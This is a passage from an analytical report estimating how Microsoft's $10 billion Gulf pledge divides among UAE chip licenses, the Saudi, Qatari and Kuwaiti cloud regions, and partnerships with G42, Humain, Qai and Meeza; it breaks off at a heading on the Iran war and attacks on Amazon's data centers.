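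Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 GPUs, and each rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts. The chips licensed in September 2025 would fill 70 to 105 racks and draw 10 to 15 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned 200 megawatts. Ordinary cloud servers could take up much of the rest. But if Microsoft meant the expansion mainly for AI, those licenses covered only a small share of the chips it would need.

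If a rack costs $4 million, which is an assumption, the same arithmetic puts the cost of the licensed chips at about $420 million at most. Filling all 200 megawatts would take about 1,400 such racks and cost about $5.7 billion, slightly more than all the capital spending Microsoft planned in the UAE for 2026 to 2029. The actual cost should be lower, because cooling may use some of the power and ordinary servers cost less per megawatt. Still, Microsoft could easily spend several billion dollars more on this project than the UAE programme allowed, without announcing another building.

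Of the 81,900 chips, Microsoft said it had accumulated the first 21,500 in the country and had permission to ship the other 60,400. It does not appear to have said since then how many of those arrived, so the total cannot be taken as the number in use.

### How licenses can hold back pledged spending

Chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center, so a missing license can delay most of a project's spending. Suppose Microsoft plans to buy $1 billion of chips for a building in 2026, but the license does not arrive until 2028. The money stays unspent for two years, and the company has little reason to start a second building while the first is half empty. If Microsoft announces a new total for 2026 to 2030 in the meantime, that total may include the $1 billion it had already announced.

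Brad Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had been on the verge of running out of computing capacity in the UAE in 2025. US officials had laid out a framework for large chip exports to the Gulf in May, but months later the Commerce Secretary had yet to issue licenses. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," Smith said. He was publicly arguing for wider chip exports and so had reason to stress the shortage, but his account is plausible given how fast Microsoft's demand for AI chips was growing worldwide.

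The US rules on chip exports kept changing. The Biden administration introduced a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule but had not formally repealed it by July 2026. A company planning data centers through 2029 had to guess which rules would apply when the buildings were ready.

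Most of that uncertainty ended for Microsoft in the UAE on 10 July 2026. The new US rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a license for advanced chips sent to the UAE but exempts a list of approved recipients. The list includes Microsoft and its subsidiaries, along with seven other American companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. All eight companies can also receive security equipment for data centers, such as thermal cameras, under a separate exception.

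The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list, and it doesn't override controls on particular uses. For example, an exporter would still need a license if it knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train AI for military intelligence. Khazna isn't on the list by name. That should matter little if Microsoft owns and runs the servers and only rents space from Khazna, but the companies have not disclosed their arrangement.

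G42's approval is less secure than Microsoft's. It lapses on 6 April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or obtains a new approval. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April. Microsoft's approval has no such expiry date, although a later administration could withdraw it.

Microsoft announced the September pledge less than eleven weeks after the rule took effect. The exemption could explain part of the increase that Smith described, because Microsoft could now plan to buy many more chips for the UAE than the 60,400 equivalents it had licenses for. It could equally have allowed the company to complete its existing UAE programme on time, which would add nothing to the total.

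The exemption also makes future purchases harder to track. Microsoft gave its chip counts when describing what its licenses permitted, and it no longer needs licenses for these shipments.

### The Qatar region

Microsoft opened its Doha data center region in August 2022, with availability zones from the start (Anderson, 2022, *Microsoft added Qatar to its list of live Datacenter regions this week*). Anderson did not give the number of zones, but Microsoft's standard design has at least three.

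Data Center Dynamics reported in January 2019 that Qatar's cabinet had given Microsoft permission to build a region, which opened more than three and a half years later. Extending an existing region is usually quicker than starting one, but new capacity that opens in Qatar in 2027 would still probably come from plans Microsoft began before the Iran war.

Microsoft also obtained Qatar's National Information Assurance certification, a government standard for information security, and says it was the first global cloud provider to do so. The certification makes it easier for public bodies to move their systems to Azure, which would eventually require more servers. Microsoft has since signed a sovereign cloud agreement in Qatar.

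There appears to be no public record of an expansion of the Doha region. A list of regional announcements from Microsoft includes the region's opening and nothing later about Qatar, but the list is short and Microsoft can add servers without announcing it. CloudPrice's *Qatar Central (Doha)* shows that the region is available to the public and offers 814 of the 1,482 kinds of virtual machine the site tracks, or 55 percent, the same proportion as in Abu Dhabi. A virtual machine is a share of a server that a customer rents and uses like a separate computer. The missing kinds include several with AI chips, which suggests that the region is used mainly for ordinary cloud services, but a price list doesn't show how many servers the region has.

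Before July 2026, US regulations put Qatar and the UAE in the same restricted group. The July rule did not change Qatar's status, so Microsoft still needs a license to send the most advanced chips to Doha. If part of the September pledge is for AI capacity in Qatar, that part faces a licensing risk that the UAE part mostly no longer faces.

Microsoft will have to spend money in Doha even if its cloud region there never grows. In 2022 the company raised its estimate of how long its servers last from four years to six. On that estimate, the servers it installed for the region's opening will be due for replacement around 2028, within the period of the pledge. Replacing them would count as capital expenditure but add little capacity for customers.

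### Capacity before and after the pledge

Microsoft must have spent money in both the UAE and Qatar, since customers could not otherwise run anything in its Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha regions, but the existence of those regions doesn't show how much. A single hall at Ajman is to have a capacity of 5 megawatts. A region with one such hall in each of three zones would have 15 megawatts, and a region ten times that size would look the same on a list of Azure locations. Leasing makes the cost even harder to estimate. Finished data centers are also weak evidence of what Microsoft will build next.

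The table sorts the known capacity by its status in September 2026.

| | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Running before the pledge | Dubai region with three zones; Abu Dhabi region; 21,500 A100-equivalents in place by November 2025 | Doha region with availability zones |
| Announced earlier, apparently unfinished | 200 megawatts from Khazna; du's data center with Microsoft, whose status is unclear | None known |
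| First mentioned in or after the pledge | No named site or stated capacity | No named site or stated capacity |

The 60,400 A100-equivalents licensed in September 2025 are hard to assign to a single row, because some may have been running by September 2026 while others may not have arrived.

The bottom row is empty because Microsoft described its plans only in general terms. Warner reported that the pledge would expand data centers, without naming any in the UAE or Qatar. Spending could still increase greatly without adding a row to the table, since Microsoft could buy chips for the Khazna buildings or more servers for Doha.

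## Saudi Arabia's built region and Kuwait's planned one

Microsoft finished the buildings for its Saudi cloud region almost two years before the September 2026 pledge. In Kuwait, it had said only that it intended to establish a region. Both projects were public before the pledge, but Microsoft had not given a cost for either.

### The Saudi timetable

Microsoft's Saudi Arabia East region is in the Eastern Province, on the Gulf coast, and has three availability zones. Microsoft gave an increasingly precise opening date in its main statements about the region.

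| Date of statement | Progress reported | Opening date given |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Intention to invest in a region | None |
| 2 December 2024 | Construction complete on three sites | 2026 |
| 10 February 2026 | Preparing for customers | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 31 August 2026 | Preparing for customers | November 2026 |

The first statement gave no location, specifications or timeline, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft planning new data center and cloud region in Saudi Arabia* (2023). Twenty-two months later, after Saudi officials had visited, Microsoft (2024) announced that construction was complete on all three zones. It added that the zones "will be equipped with state-of-the-art hardware", so at least some of the servers had not yet been installed.

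Microsoft (2026) posted the fourth-quarter date eighteen days before the Iran war began. On 31 August, the first day of the LEAP conference in Riyadh, Microsoft (2026) narrowed it to November. The war had not delayed the public date, which supports, at least for this project, Brad Smith's remark that Microsoft was sustaining the investments it had planned before the conflict.

Each new date fell late in the period Microsoft had previously given. In 2024 the company gave only the year, 2026, and it needed at least eleven months of that year.

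Microsoft planned to open the region 23 months after declaring construction complete, a gap about as long as the construction itself. It did not explain the gap. "Construction" may have meant little more than the buildings, with much of the electrical and network equipment still to install. Official checks may also have taken time, since Microsoft (2026) mentioned site visits by government and regulatory delegations over the previous year. Or Microsoft may have sent scarce servers to other countries first.

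### Whether the region had opened by December

Neither Microsoft nor the established press appears to have reported by early December 2026 that the Saudi region had opened. The Saudi ministry's notice, MCIT's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026), dates from 1 September and describes the opening as a future event, so its remark about a new phase in Microsoft's investment is not evidence that the region opened in November. Asharq Al-Awsat's article of the same title (2026) repeats much of the notice's wording and adds no independent confirmation.

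Microsoft's own lists don't show whether Saudi Arabia East is available either. The *Azure regions list* did not include it in June 2026. By October, a separate Microsoft page of Azure locations did, but in a single list of regions that were "available or coming soon".

The most recent evidence is a software company's blog post, آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026). It reported on 28 November that Microsoft's list, last updated six days earlier, still marked the region as coming soon and placed it in Dammam, the capital of the Eastern Province. The blog is a weak source, and Microsoft could have opened the region after the update. The post also warned against reading the label as proof of a delay, because Microsoft often changes such pages only on the day a region opens.

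Still, the region was probably not yet generally open to customers at the start of December. Microsoft had advertised a November opening at a major conference alongside a Saudi deputy minister, and it would have had good reason to publicize the opening. It may have given a few customers early access without announcing it. An opening in late December would miss the November date but still fall within the promised fourth quarter.

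A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the $10 billion, because Microsoft would have spent most of the money needed to open the region by then. A delay of a year would matter more, because it would push purchases of additional servers, which usually follow customer demand, toward the end of the pledge period or beyond it.

### What the Saudi region could add to the $10 billion

Microsoft had finished the original construction by December 2024, so the pledge can't include it unless payments were still outstanding. The pledge could include servers, later expansion and running costs.

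Microsoft has not published the region's size, but a hypothetical example shows how the costs might divide. Suppose each of the three zones has 10 megawatts of capacity. At $11 million per megawatt, the buildings and their power and cooling equipment would have cost $330 million. Filling them with ordinary servers at $12 million per megawatt would cost another $360 million. Filling them instead with AI racks, at $4 million for every 140 kilowatts, would cost about $860 million. If the region ran constantly at full load, electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $18 million a year, or about $74 million from 2027 through 2030.

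On these assumptions, more than half of the total is spent after construction, mostly on servers. The timing of those purchases therefore matters far more to the pledge than the electricity bill.

Microsoft has to install and test servers before customers arrive, so it would have needed the first ones in place well before November 2026. The pledge probably excludes most of these servers if it counts spending from 23 September, but it includes any bought in 2026 if it counts from January. The starting date therefore matters especially in Saudi Arabia, where 2026 was the final year of preparation.

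Microsoft will probably add more servers later, because cloud companies rarely fill a new region when it opens. In its August statement, Microsoft promised local hosting only for "eligible workloads and data" and access to "supported" services, which suggests some Azure services will arrive after the opening. But the company has already built all three zones, so it won't have to pay for an upgrade like the one its Dubai region received after opening.

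Some of the first demand will come from organizations that already use Azure. In its 2024 statement, Microsoft named the Ministry of Education's Madrasati platform, which tracks the activities of 7 million students and teachers. Azure had no Saudi region at the time, so the platform presumably ran at least partly in other countries. Moving it to Saudi Arabia would require servers there but free capacity elsewhere. Microsoft's spending in the Gulf would rise, but its worldwide spending might rise much less.

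Competition may limit how quickly Microsoft's Saudi region grows. Google has run a region in Dammam since 2023 and Oracle has two in the kingdom, according to آيفينيكس, so customers that had to keep their data in Saudi Arabia could already do so. Some will be reluctant to move because changing cloud providers is expensive. But many organizations that depend on Microsoft's office software may have been waiting for a local Azure region.

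The August statement cited another IDC study sponsored by Microsoft. IDC expected Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers to generate $44 billion in new revenue in Saudi Arabia between 2027 and 2030, and attributed about 13.4 percent of that, or $5.9 billion, to Saudi Arabia East.

IDC's earlier Saudi study projected that partners would earn about $8 for every dollar that went to Microsoft. If that ratio still held, Microsoft would receive at most about $650 million of the $5.9 billion over the four years. Microsoft would be unlikely to spend several billion dollars on the region in that period if it expected to receive so little from it. This is only weak evidence that the Saudi share of the pledge is modest, because the ratio is old and Microsoft may be building for the 2030s.

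It is also unclear who owns the buildings. If Microsoft rents them, rent paid after September 2026 could count toward the pledge, as could rent on any older lease. Server purchases would be unaffected.

Microsoft also has Saudi costs unrelated to its cloud region's capacity. In February, it said it was expanding its regional headquarters in the kingdom and continuing to invest in an innovation hub there. The pledge could include this spending and the company's Saudi skills commitments.

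### The agreement with Kuwait

Microsoft and Kuwait signed a partnership agreement on 5 March 2025. The Central Agency for Information Technology, which coordinates government computing, and the Communication and Information Technology Regulatory Authority represented the government. Arab Times' *Kuwait partners with Microsoft to drive AI innovation and digital growth* (2025) described the aims as faster digital transformation and a stronger position for Kuwait as a regional hub. Arab News' *Kuwaiti tech authorities partner with Microsoft in digital transformation drive* (2025) also listed economic diversification, entrepreneurship and training for jobs in new technologies.

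The cloud region was by far the most expensive item in the agreement, but Microsoft (2025) announced only its "intent to establish" an "AI powered Azure Region". Some press reports were less cautious. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft, Kuwait plan new AI-ready Azure region* reported that Microsoft "will establish" the region, and Al Bawaba's *Microsoft announces plans for AI data centers in Kuwait* (2025) referred to multiple AI data centers. A region with three availability zones has at least three data centers, so "multiple" need not mean a larger project.

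"AI powered" could mean either a region with thousands of advanced chips for running AI models or an ordinary region from which customers can use Microsoft's AI products. The first could cost several times as much. Microsoft would also probably need a US export license for the most advanced chips, since the July 2026 exemption covered only the UAE.

According to Middle East AI News, Microsoft also committed to setting up a Technology Innovation Hub with an AI Innovation Center and a Cloud Center of Excellence. The two sides planned to introduce Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the company's office software, across Kuwait's government organizations.

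The government's clearest role was therefore as a customer. Copilot subscriptions would bring Microsoft revenue, and a government that uses the company's software widely is a likely first customer for a local region. But published accounts of the agreement do not appear to mention a minimum purchase, a grant of land or a guaranteed power supply. Power could be a serious obstacle, because Kuwait had to impose planned electricity cuts in 2024 and 2025.

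The minister of state for communications, Omar Al-Omar, presented the agreement to Kuwait's Council of Ministers, Al Bawaba reported. This high-level attention may help the project get permits, but it is not evidence that the cabinet approved any money.

Microsoft does not appear to have published a site, a construction start, an opening date or a budget for its planned Kuwait region. In March 2026, a year after the signing, the Kuwait entry on Microsoft's page of regional data center news was still the original statement of intent. Microsoft's October list of Azure locations left out Kuwait, but this means little because it also omitted Thailand, where Microsoft had announced a region, and India South Central, whose opening the company celebrated on the same page.

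### Kuwait's innovation center

Microsoft's innovation center in Kuwait opened on 15 November 2026. The opening appears to fulfill part of the company's 2025 commitments and shows that the partnership was still active after the war began. The center is not a cloud region, though readers could mistake it for one from a headline about a new "AI center".

At an innovation center, customers see products, attend workshops and build prototypes of their own systems with help from specialists. Microsoft described its planned Saudi hub this way. Such a center needs little more than offices, meeting rooms and staff, because the computing can take place in a data center hundreds of kilometers away. A Kuwaiti bank that tests an AI assistant at the center may well be using servers in Dubai or Doha.

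A cloud region needs land, a large power supply and thousands of servers. A Kuwaiti ministry that must keep its records inside the country could store them in a cloud region in Kuwait, but not in an innovation center.

The costs differ just as much. If the center had 50 staff and cost $200,000 a year per person, including premises, it would cost $10 million a year and a little over $40 million by the end of 2030, about 0.4 percent of the pledge. The staff figure is a guess, but even a center several times as large would account for only a small share of the pledge.

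The opening is also poor evidence that a region will follow. A center can attract customers whose demand later justifies local data centers, but Microsoft could equally run one for years while serving Kuwait from neighboring countries.

### A finished building and an intention

The Saudi buildings are strong evidence of Microsoft's commitment. The company has already paid for their construction or taken on the rent, and would lose much of that money by abandoning the region. Equipping an existing building is also cheaper than starting again elsewhere. Microsoft will therefore very probably spend more in Saudi Arabia by 2030, though the finished buildings mean that it decided on much of the project years ago.

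Microsoft could still drop its planned Kuwait region at little cost, unlike the one it has built in Saudi Arabia, so its statement of intent is weaker evidence that it will spend the money. But if it goes ahead, almost all the spending on land, buildings and servers would come after September 2026. Kuwait could therefore account for a much larger part of the pledge than its small market would suggest.

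All of that would be newly announced, but most of it may have been decided earlier. Microsoft announced its intention eleven months before the war, so the region may be one of the investments that Smith said the company was "sustaining". But a company can state an intention before its board approves a budget, so the actual decision may have come much later, perhaps in 2026.

Microsoft also used the word "intent" for Saudi Arabia in February 2023 and later finished the buildings there, so the word alone should not count heavily against the Kuwait project. The lack of construction news from Kuwait also does not prove that nothing has happened. Microsoft seems to have published little about the Saudi sites before it announced their completion, and Kuwait had not reached the same point in its timetable by December 2026.

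### How earlier timetables bear on 2030

Microsoft's cloud regions in the Gulf have taken very different amounts of time to open after being announced. The company announced its UAE regions in March 2018, and their opening was announced fifteen months later. The table compares this timeline with those for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait.

| Country | First public step | Opening | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
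| UAE | March 2018, company announcement | June 2019 | 15 |
| Qatar | January 2019, report of cabinet permission | August 2022 | 43 |
| Saudi Arabia | February 2023, statement of intent | November 2026 at the earliest | At least 45 |
| Kuwait | March 2025, statement of intent | No date published | 21 by December 2026 |

The starting points are not quite equivalent. Microsoft may have done much of the work in the UAE before it announced anything, whereas Qatar's cabinet probably gave permission early in the process. Still, the two more recent regions each took more than three and a half years.

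Kuwait's region would open in October 2028 at Qatar's pace, and in December 2028 or later at Saudi Arabia's. Either date falls within the pledge period, with at least a year to spare if the period ends in 2029 and two if it ends in 2030. But if Microsoft was still at the very beginning in December 2026, the region would open in September 2030 or later at the Saudi pace. That would be too late for a 2029 end date and leave only a few months before a 2030 one.

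A faster schedule may be possible. Amazon Web Services announced a Saudi region in March 2024 and planned to open it in December 2026, according to آيفينيكس. That schedule would be 33 months, a year less than Microsoft needed there.

The table makes Microsoft's record look better than it is because, apart from Kuwait's, it includes only regions that opened or came close to opening. The company announced regions in Greece and Taiwan in October 2020, and neither was on Microsoft's list in June 2026, five years and eight months later. A region in Kuwait that took just as long would open in November 2030. These cases are a good reason not to treat a statement of intent as a reliable date, even from a company that usually builds what it announces.

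Saudi Arabia East will therefore very likely be running well before 2030. Kuwait's region seems more likely than not to open by the end of 2030, but an opening by the end of 2029 is much less certain because no site or construction start is public yet.

Such delays are less likely to keep Microsoft from meeting its $10 billion pledge, which commits it to spending the money by 2030 but not to opening any particular region by then. Microsoft pays for land, construction and many of the servers before a region opens, so most of the initial cost of a Kuwaiti region that opened in 2031 could still count toward the total. Even if Microsoft never started building in Kuwait, it could reach $10 billion by buying more chips for the UAE.

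## Agreements with G42, Humain, Qai and other partners

Besides running its own data centers, Microsoft works with local technology companies in the Gulf, most of which have close ties to the state. Depending on the agreement, Microsoft pays the partner, sells to it, or contributes little more than its name and some staff time. Only Microsoft's own spending can count toward the $10 billion.

| Partner | Who owns it | Main agreement | Microsoft's part |
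|---|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Abu Dhabi investors, with Microsoft as a minority shareholder | Share purchase and assurance agreement, 2024 | Paid $1.5 billion |
| Core42, UAE | G42 | Sovereign cloud on Azure | Sells cloud services |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | Partnership, August 2026 | Sells services and supplies engineers |
| Qai, Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | Cooperation in "selected areas" | Mostly undisclosed |
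| Meeza, Qatar | Shareholders on Qatar's stock exchange | Sovereign private cloud, October 2026 | Supplies software |

### The stake in G42

G42 builds data centers, sells cloud services and develops AI models. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, and its investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. Microsoft bought its minority stake in 2024 and received a board seat, which Brad Smith holds, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. The seat lets Microsoft vote on board decisions and see G42's plans, but does not give it control of the company.

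Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 is almost certainly not part of the September pledge. Microsoft paid it two years earlier, and TradeArabia described the pledge as capital and operating expenditure, which would not normally include buying shares. *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that about $2 billion of the pledge was new and the rest was the $7.9 billion left in the UAE programme. Microsoft listed no equity in that $7.9 billion. Bloomberg is a stronger source for this overlap than TMTPost.

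Unlike electricity or salaries, the stake is something Microsoft could sell later, and G42 can spend the money it received outside the UAE.

Money flows between Microsoft and G42 in both directions, which makes double counting easy. As part of the 2024 deal, G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, so it is also Microsoft's customer. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building capacity for Microsoft. For example, if G42 used $200 million of Microsoft's investment to build a data center, and Microsoft then took the building on a finance lease worth $200 million, Microsoft's UAE figures would include $400 million for one $200 million building, half as equity and half as capital expenditure. Both entries would be correct, but anyone using the total to estimate construction would get double the true amount.

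In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation to promote standards for AI. Microsoft described the foundation's work in its UAE post but gave no budget.

### Why Washington wanted assurances

Along with the share purchase, Microsoft and G42 made a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between two private companies. They developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft said it adapted the text after hearing from members of both parties in Congress. The UAE post gives the date only as "last April", which most likely means April 2024 because the agreement accompanied the share purchase.

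The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, the physical security of data centers, export controls, data protection and checks on customers.

These conditions were partly a response to G42's past work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Members of Congress had pressed the Commerce Department to investigate. G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, but US officials wanted more than a promise before allowing large numbers of advanced chips into data centers connected with the company.

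Customer checks address a problem that controls on chip shipments can miss. A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing any by renting computing time in Abu Dhabi over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary registered in a third country. The cloud provider is best placed to notice, but only if it finds out who its customers are and who owns them. Physical security also matters because an intruder could steal chips or copy an AI model from a server.

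Washington also had a commercial interest. Constantin noted that it has pushed the region to buy American rather than Chinese technology. A G42 that runs on Azure is a large customer for Microsoft instead of Huawei.

The agreement probably costs Microsoft little beyond compliance staff and audits. It affects spending mainly indirectly. Microsoft said it had secured its early chip licenses largely because of its work to meet US security conditions. The agreement therefore helps explain how the UAE programme became possible, but it is not evidence of an increase in September 2026.

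Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text, so outsiders can't tell what penalties a breach would bring or how much of the audits either government can see.

### Core42's sovereign cloud

Core42, G42's cloud and computing unit, uses Azure to sell a sovereign cloud, which keeps data and control under the state's law. Microsoft and Core42 have promoted a version called a sovereign public cloud, including in a joint white paper listed on Microsoft's regional news page. Its customers share the large data centers of an ordinary cloud region, while a local company adds controls such as limits on where data may go and who holds the encryption keys.

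A ministry that uses such a service would typically pay Core42, which would in turn pay Microsoft for Azure. Microsoft is responsible for the Azure servers, so it has to buy more of them if enough ministries sign up.

Amr Kamel, Microsoft's general manager for the UAE, linked the 200 megawatts from Khazna to the expansion of sovereign Azure services for government and private clients, according to Nukta's *Microsoft boosts UAE footprint*. That expansion is already part of the UAE programme, so a new Core42 contract would increase Microsoft's planned spending only if customers needed more capacity than the company had already decided to build.

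### Humain

Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to Converge Digest's *Saudi Arabia launches HUMAIN to spearhead global AI infrastructure*. Humain builds data centers and sells its own cloud services, so it is both a partner and a possible competitor of Microsoft.

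Humain (2026) announced its partnership with Microsoft on 26 August 2026 and described two initial projects. In the first, the companies intend to offer ALLaM, Humain's family of Arabic language models, through Microsoft Foundry, a platform where developers choose AI models and build software with them. They also intend to let organizations use ALLaM in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the second, engineers from both companies will work directly with customers to find uses for AI and deploy it.

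The release gives no financial figures. Offering ALLaM on Foundry requires some computing capacity, but Microsoft already runs many other models there, and customers pay for what they use. The engineers' salaries are a running cost, though customers may pay for some of their work.

Zainab Al-Amin, a Microsoft executive, gave a slightly broader account to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. She said the partnership included providing Microsoft's services to Humain, which makes Humain a customer, as the Kuwaiti government is under its 2025 agreement, and that engineers from the two companies would develop new AI models together. The August release listed models only among the areas the companies might explore later. Neither account indicates who would pay to train them.

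Five days after the first announcement, Humain said at the LEAP conference that the partnership was expanding to include a new AI product for businesses and an AI PC. The companies plan to sell Humain One, Humain's AI software for businesses, together with Microsoft 365 Copilot on Azure. They aim to reach one million business users across the Middle East and Africa, according to The Datatech Times' *Microsoft and HUMAIN launch AI productivity bundle for MEA enterprises* (2026).

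At $30 a month for each of those users, Copilot would bring in $360 million a year before discounts and any share for Humain. That would be revenue for Microsoft and doesn't belong in an estimate of its investment.

A successful product would still raise Microsoft's costs, because Copilot uses chips and electricity every time it answers a question. Part of this cost could count toward the $10 billion if Microsoft served the users from Gulf data centers. But the users could be in Nigeria or South Africa and the servers outside the Gulf, in which case even a very successful product might add little to Gulf spending.

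Microsoft and Humain grew closer in August 2026, but the published terms don't commit Microsoft to build anything. Humain's deals with other American companies involve much larger stated sums. Converge Digest listed a $10 billion partnership with the chip company AMD and a $5 billion collaboration with Amazon Web Services, and reported that Humain's deals would build up to 500 megawatts of AI computing capacity in five years. Partnership totals like these often combine what both sides expect to spend, so they can't be assigned to one company without more detail. Chips bought by Humain would count as Humain's spending even if Microsoft's software ran on them.

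Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was not planning capital investments in Humain or Qai. This probably means it doesn't intend to buy shares in either company, as it did with G42. Microsoft could still spend money on its own Saudi and Qatari data centers, or pay either company as a supplier. For example, it could rent space in a Humain data center, and the rent or the value of the lease could count toward the pledge. Humain and Microsoft said infrastructure was among the areas they might explore, but neither appears to have announced such a deal.

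### Saudi memoranda of understanding

Microsoft has also signed memoranda of understanding with Saudi state-owned companies. A memorandum usually records the parties' intentions before they negotiate a contract.

PIF announced an agreement with Microsoft and the Saudi Information Technology Company (SITE) to explore sovereign cloud services in the kingdom. The agreement is non-binding and subject to regulatory approvals. The partners agreed to assess how Microsoft's sovereign cloud could meet Saudi requirements and to work together on research. They did not state a budget.

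If the project went ahead, its design would determine whether Microsoft or SITE paid for the servers. Microsoft could buy them and offer the service from Saudi Arabia East, its new cloud region, or SITE could buy them and run Microsoft's software on them. Saudi ministries might notice little difference, but Microsoft's capital expenditure could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars if the service became large.

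The oil company Aramco has a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft too. Zawya's *Aramco signs MoU with Microsoft to help advance industrial AI* reported that Aramco would explore industrial AI tools built on Azure and ways to improve its employees' digital skills. Aramco would mainly be a customer. Its interest makes Saudi demand for Azure more likely but doesn't show that Microsoft needs more capacity than it had planned for its new region.

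### Qai and Meeza in Qatar

Qai is Qatar's national AI company and belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. Smith said only that Microsoft was working with Qai and Humain "in selected areas that are priorities for them". The August announcements show some of those areas for Humain. Microsoft and Qai do not appear to have published a comparable agreement, so it is unclear whether Qai buys Microsoft's services, resells them or does something else.

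In October 2026, Qai was installing advanced AI chips in a data center run by Meeza, a Qatari technology company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Qai supplies the chips, and Meeza provides the space, power and day-to-day management. Microsoft works with both companies but has no stated role in the project, so the installation does not by itself show that Microsoft is expanding in Qatar.

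Meeza began as a joint venture of the Qatar Foundation, a state-backed organization, and later listed its shares in Doha. On 14 October 2026, three weeks after the September pledge, Meeza and Microsoft announced plans for a sovereign private cloud in Qatar. Unlike Core42's public cloud, this service will run outside Microsoft's data centers. It uses Azure Local, software that runs Azure services on servers at a site chosen by the customer or a local operator.

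Gulf Times' *Meeza, Microsoft to bring Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud to Qatar* (2026) reports that Meeza will supply the hardware, data center, network connections and continuing management, while Microsoft will supply the Azure Local technology. If, for example, Meeza bought 500 servers with 64 processor cores each, at $30,000 per server, and paid Microsoft $10 a month per core, it would spend $15 million on hardware. Microsoft would receive about $3.8 million a year in new revenue without buying any servers.

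The agreement could raise or lower what Microsoft needs to spend in Qatar, but the net effect is likely to be small compared with $10 billion. A ministry that keeps its records on Meeza's servers doesn't need the same space in Microsoft's Doha region. But Meeza also plans to connect its service to the public Azure cloud so that customers can back up eligible data there, and those backups would need storage, some of it probably in Doha.

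A November announcement is more likely to involve Microsoft's own equipment. The Peninsula's *Microsoft, MCIT brings Azure OpenAI services to Qatar* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Qatar's communications ministry highlighted the availability of Foundry models in the country. If the models run in the Doha region, Microsoft must have AI chips there. Any such chips were probably part of an earlier plan, because the announcement came only seven weeks after the September pledge, which is very little time to obtain an export license, ship chips and install them. Microsoft could also be offering the models to Qatari customers while doing some of the computing in another country.

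### Skills commitments

Microsoft has promised to train one million people in the UAE by the end of 2027 and three million in Saudi Arabia by 2030. It works with governments, schools and nonprofits on the training. The pledge's operating expenditure may include some of the training costs.

The UAE commitment dates from November 2024. A year later, Microsoft said it was "well on our way" to meeting the target but did not give the number of people trained so far. In a post about its Elevate UAE training program that week, Microsoft described several large projects:

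- 100,000 teachers and students were to receive training through a partnership with the government's AI ministry.
- GEMS, a private school company, was expanding training for 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students.
- An initiative for government employees aimed to reach 120,000 people. Its next phase was to give 55,000 of them credentials through courses developed with G42.
- Online courses had given credentials to more than 58,000 learners, and 1,200 senior officials had taken leadership training.

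These projects would reach about 440,000 people, less than half of the one million target, even if every planned place is filled and nobody is counted twice. Microsoft may have other programs that make up the difference, but the post does not show how the company would reach the target.

It is also unclear what counts as training. Microsoft does not appear to have published a minimum number of hours or a test that a person must pass to count toward either target. A credential shows that someone completed a course, but Microsoft's UAE projects also include workshops and access to Copilot in schools, and a student with access may hardly use the software.

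The Saudi count has a similar problem. In August 2026, Microsoft said it had helped 1.6 million people there acquire "digital and AI skills", and presented this as progress toward three million people with AI skills. The first category is broader because it could include, for example, a spreadsheet course that teaches no AI skills.

Al-Amin gave Al-Eqtisadiah the same total but described it as the number of people trained in the basics of AI since April. If she meant April 2026, Microsoft trained about 320,000 people a month. It would need to train only about 27,000 a month to reach the remaining 1.4 million by the end of 2030. The faster rate would be easier to achieve if Microsoft counted short courses or people trained by its partners.

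This training would be a small part of the $10 billion, even at a generous estimate of $50 per person. Training the remaining 1.4 million Saudis would cost $70 million, or 0.7 percent of the pledge, and training the entire UAE target again would cost another $50 million. The figures could look larger if Microsoft counted free software at its list price, although giving a school access to Copilot costs the company much less. Both training targets were public before 23 September 2026, so any money the pledge includes for them continues earlier commitments.

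## What the Iran war changed in Microsoft's Gulf plans

The war began on 28 February 2026, when US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Before the war, Microsoft had already published its UAE figures and announced its Saudi and Kuwaiti cloud regions. These disclosures allow a rough test of Brad Smith's claim that the company has since added to its prewar plans, because anything it added in response to the war should not have been public before then.

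### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

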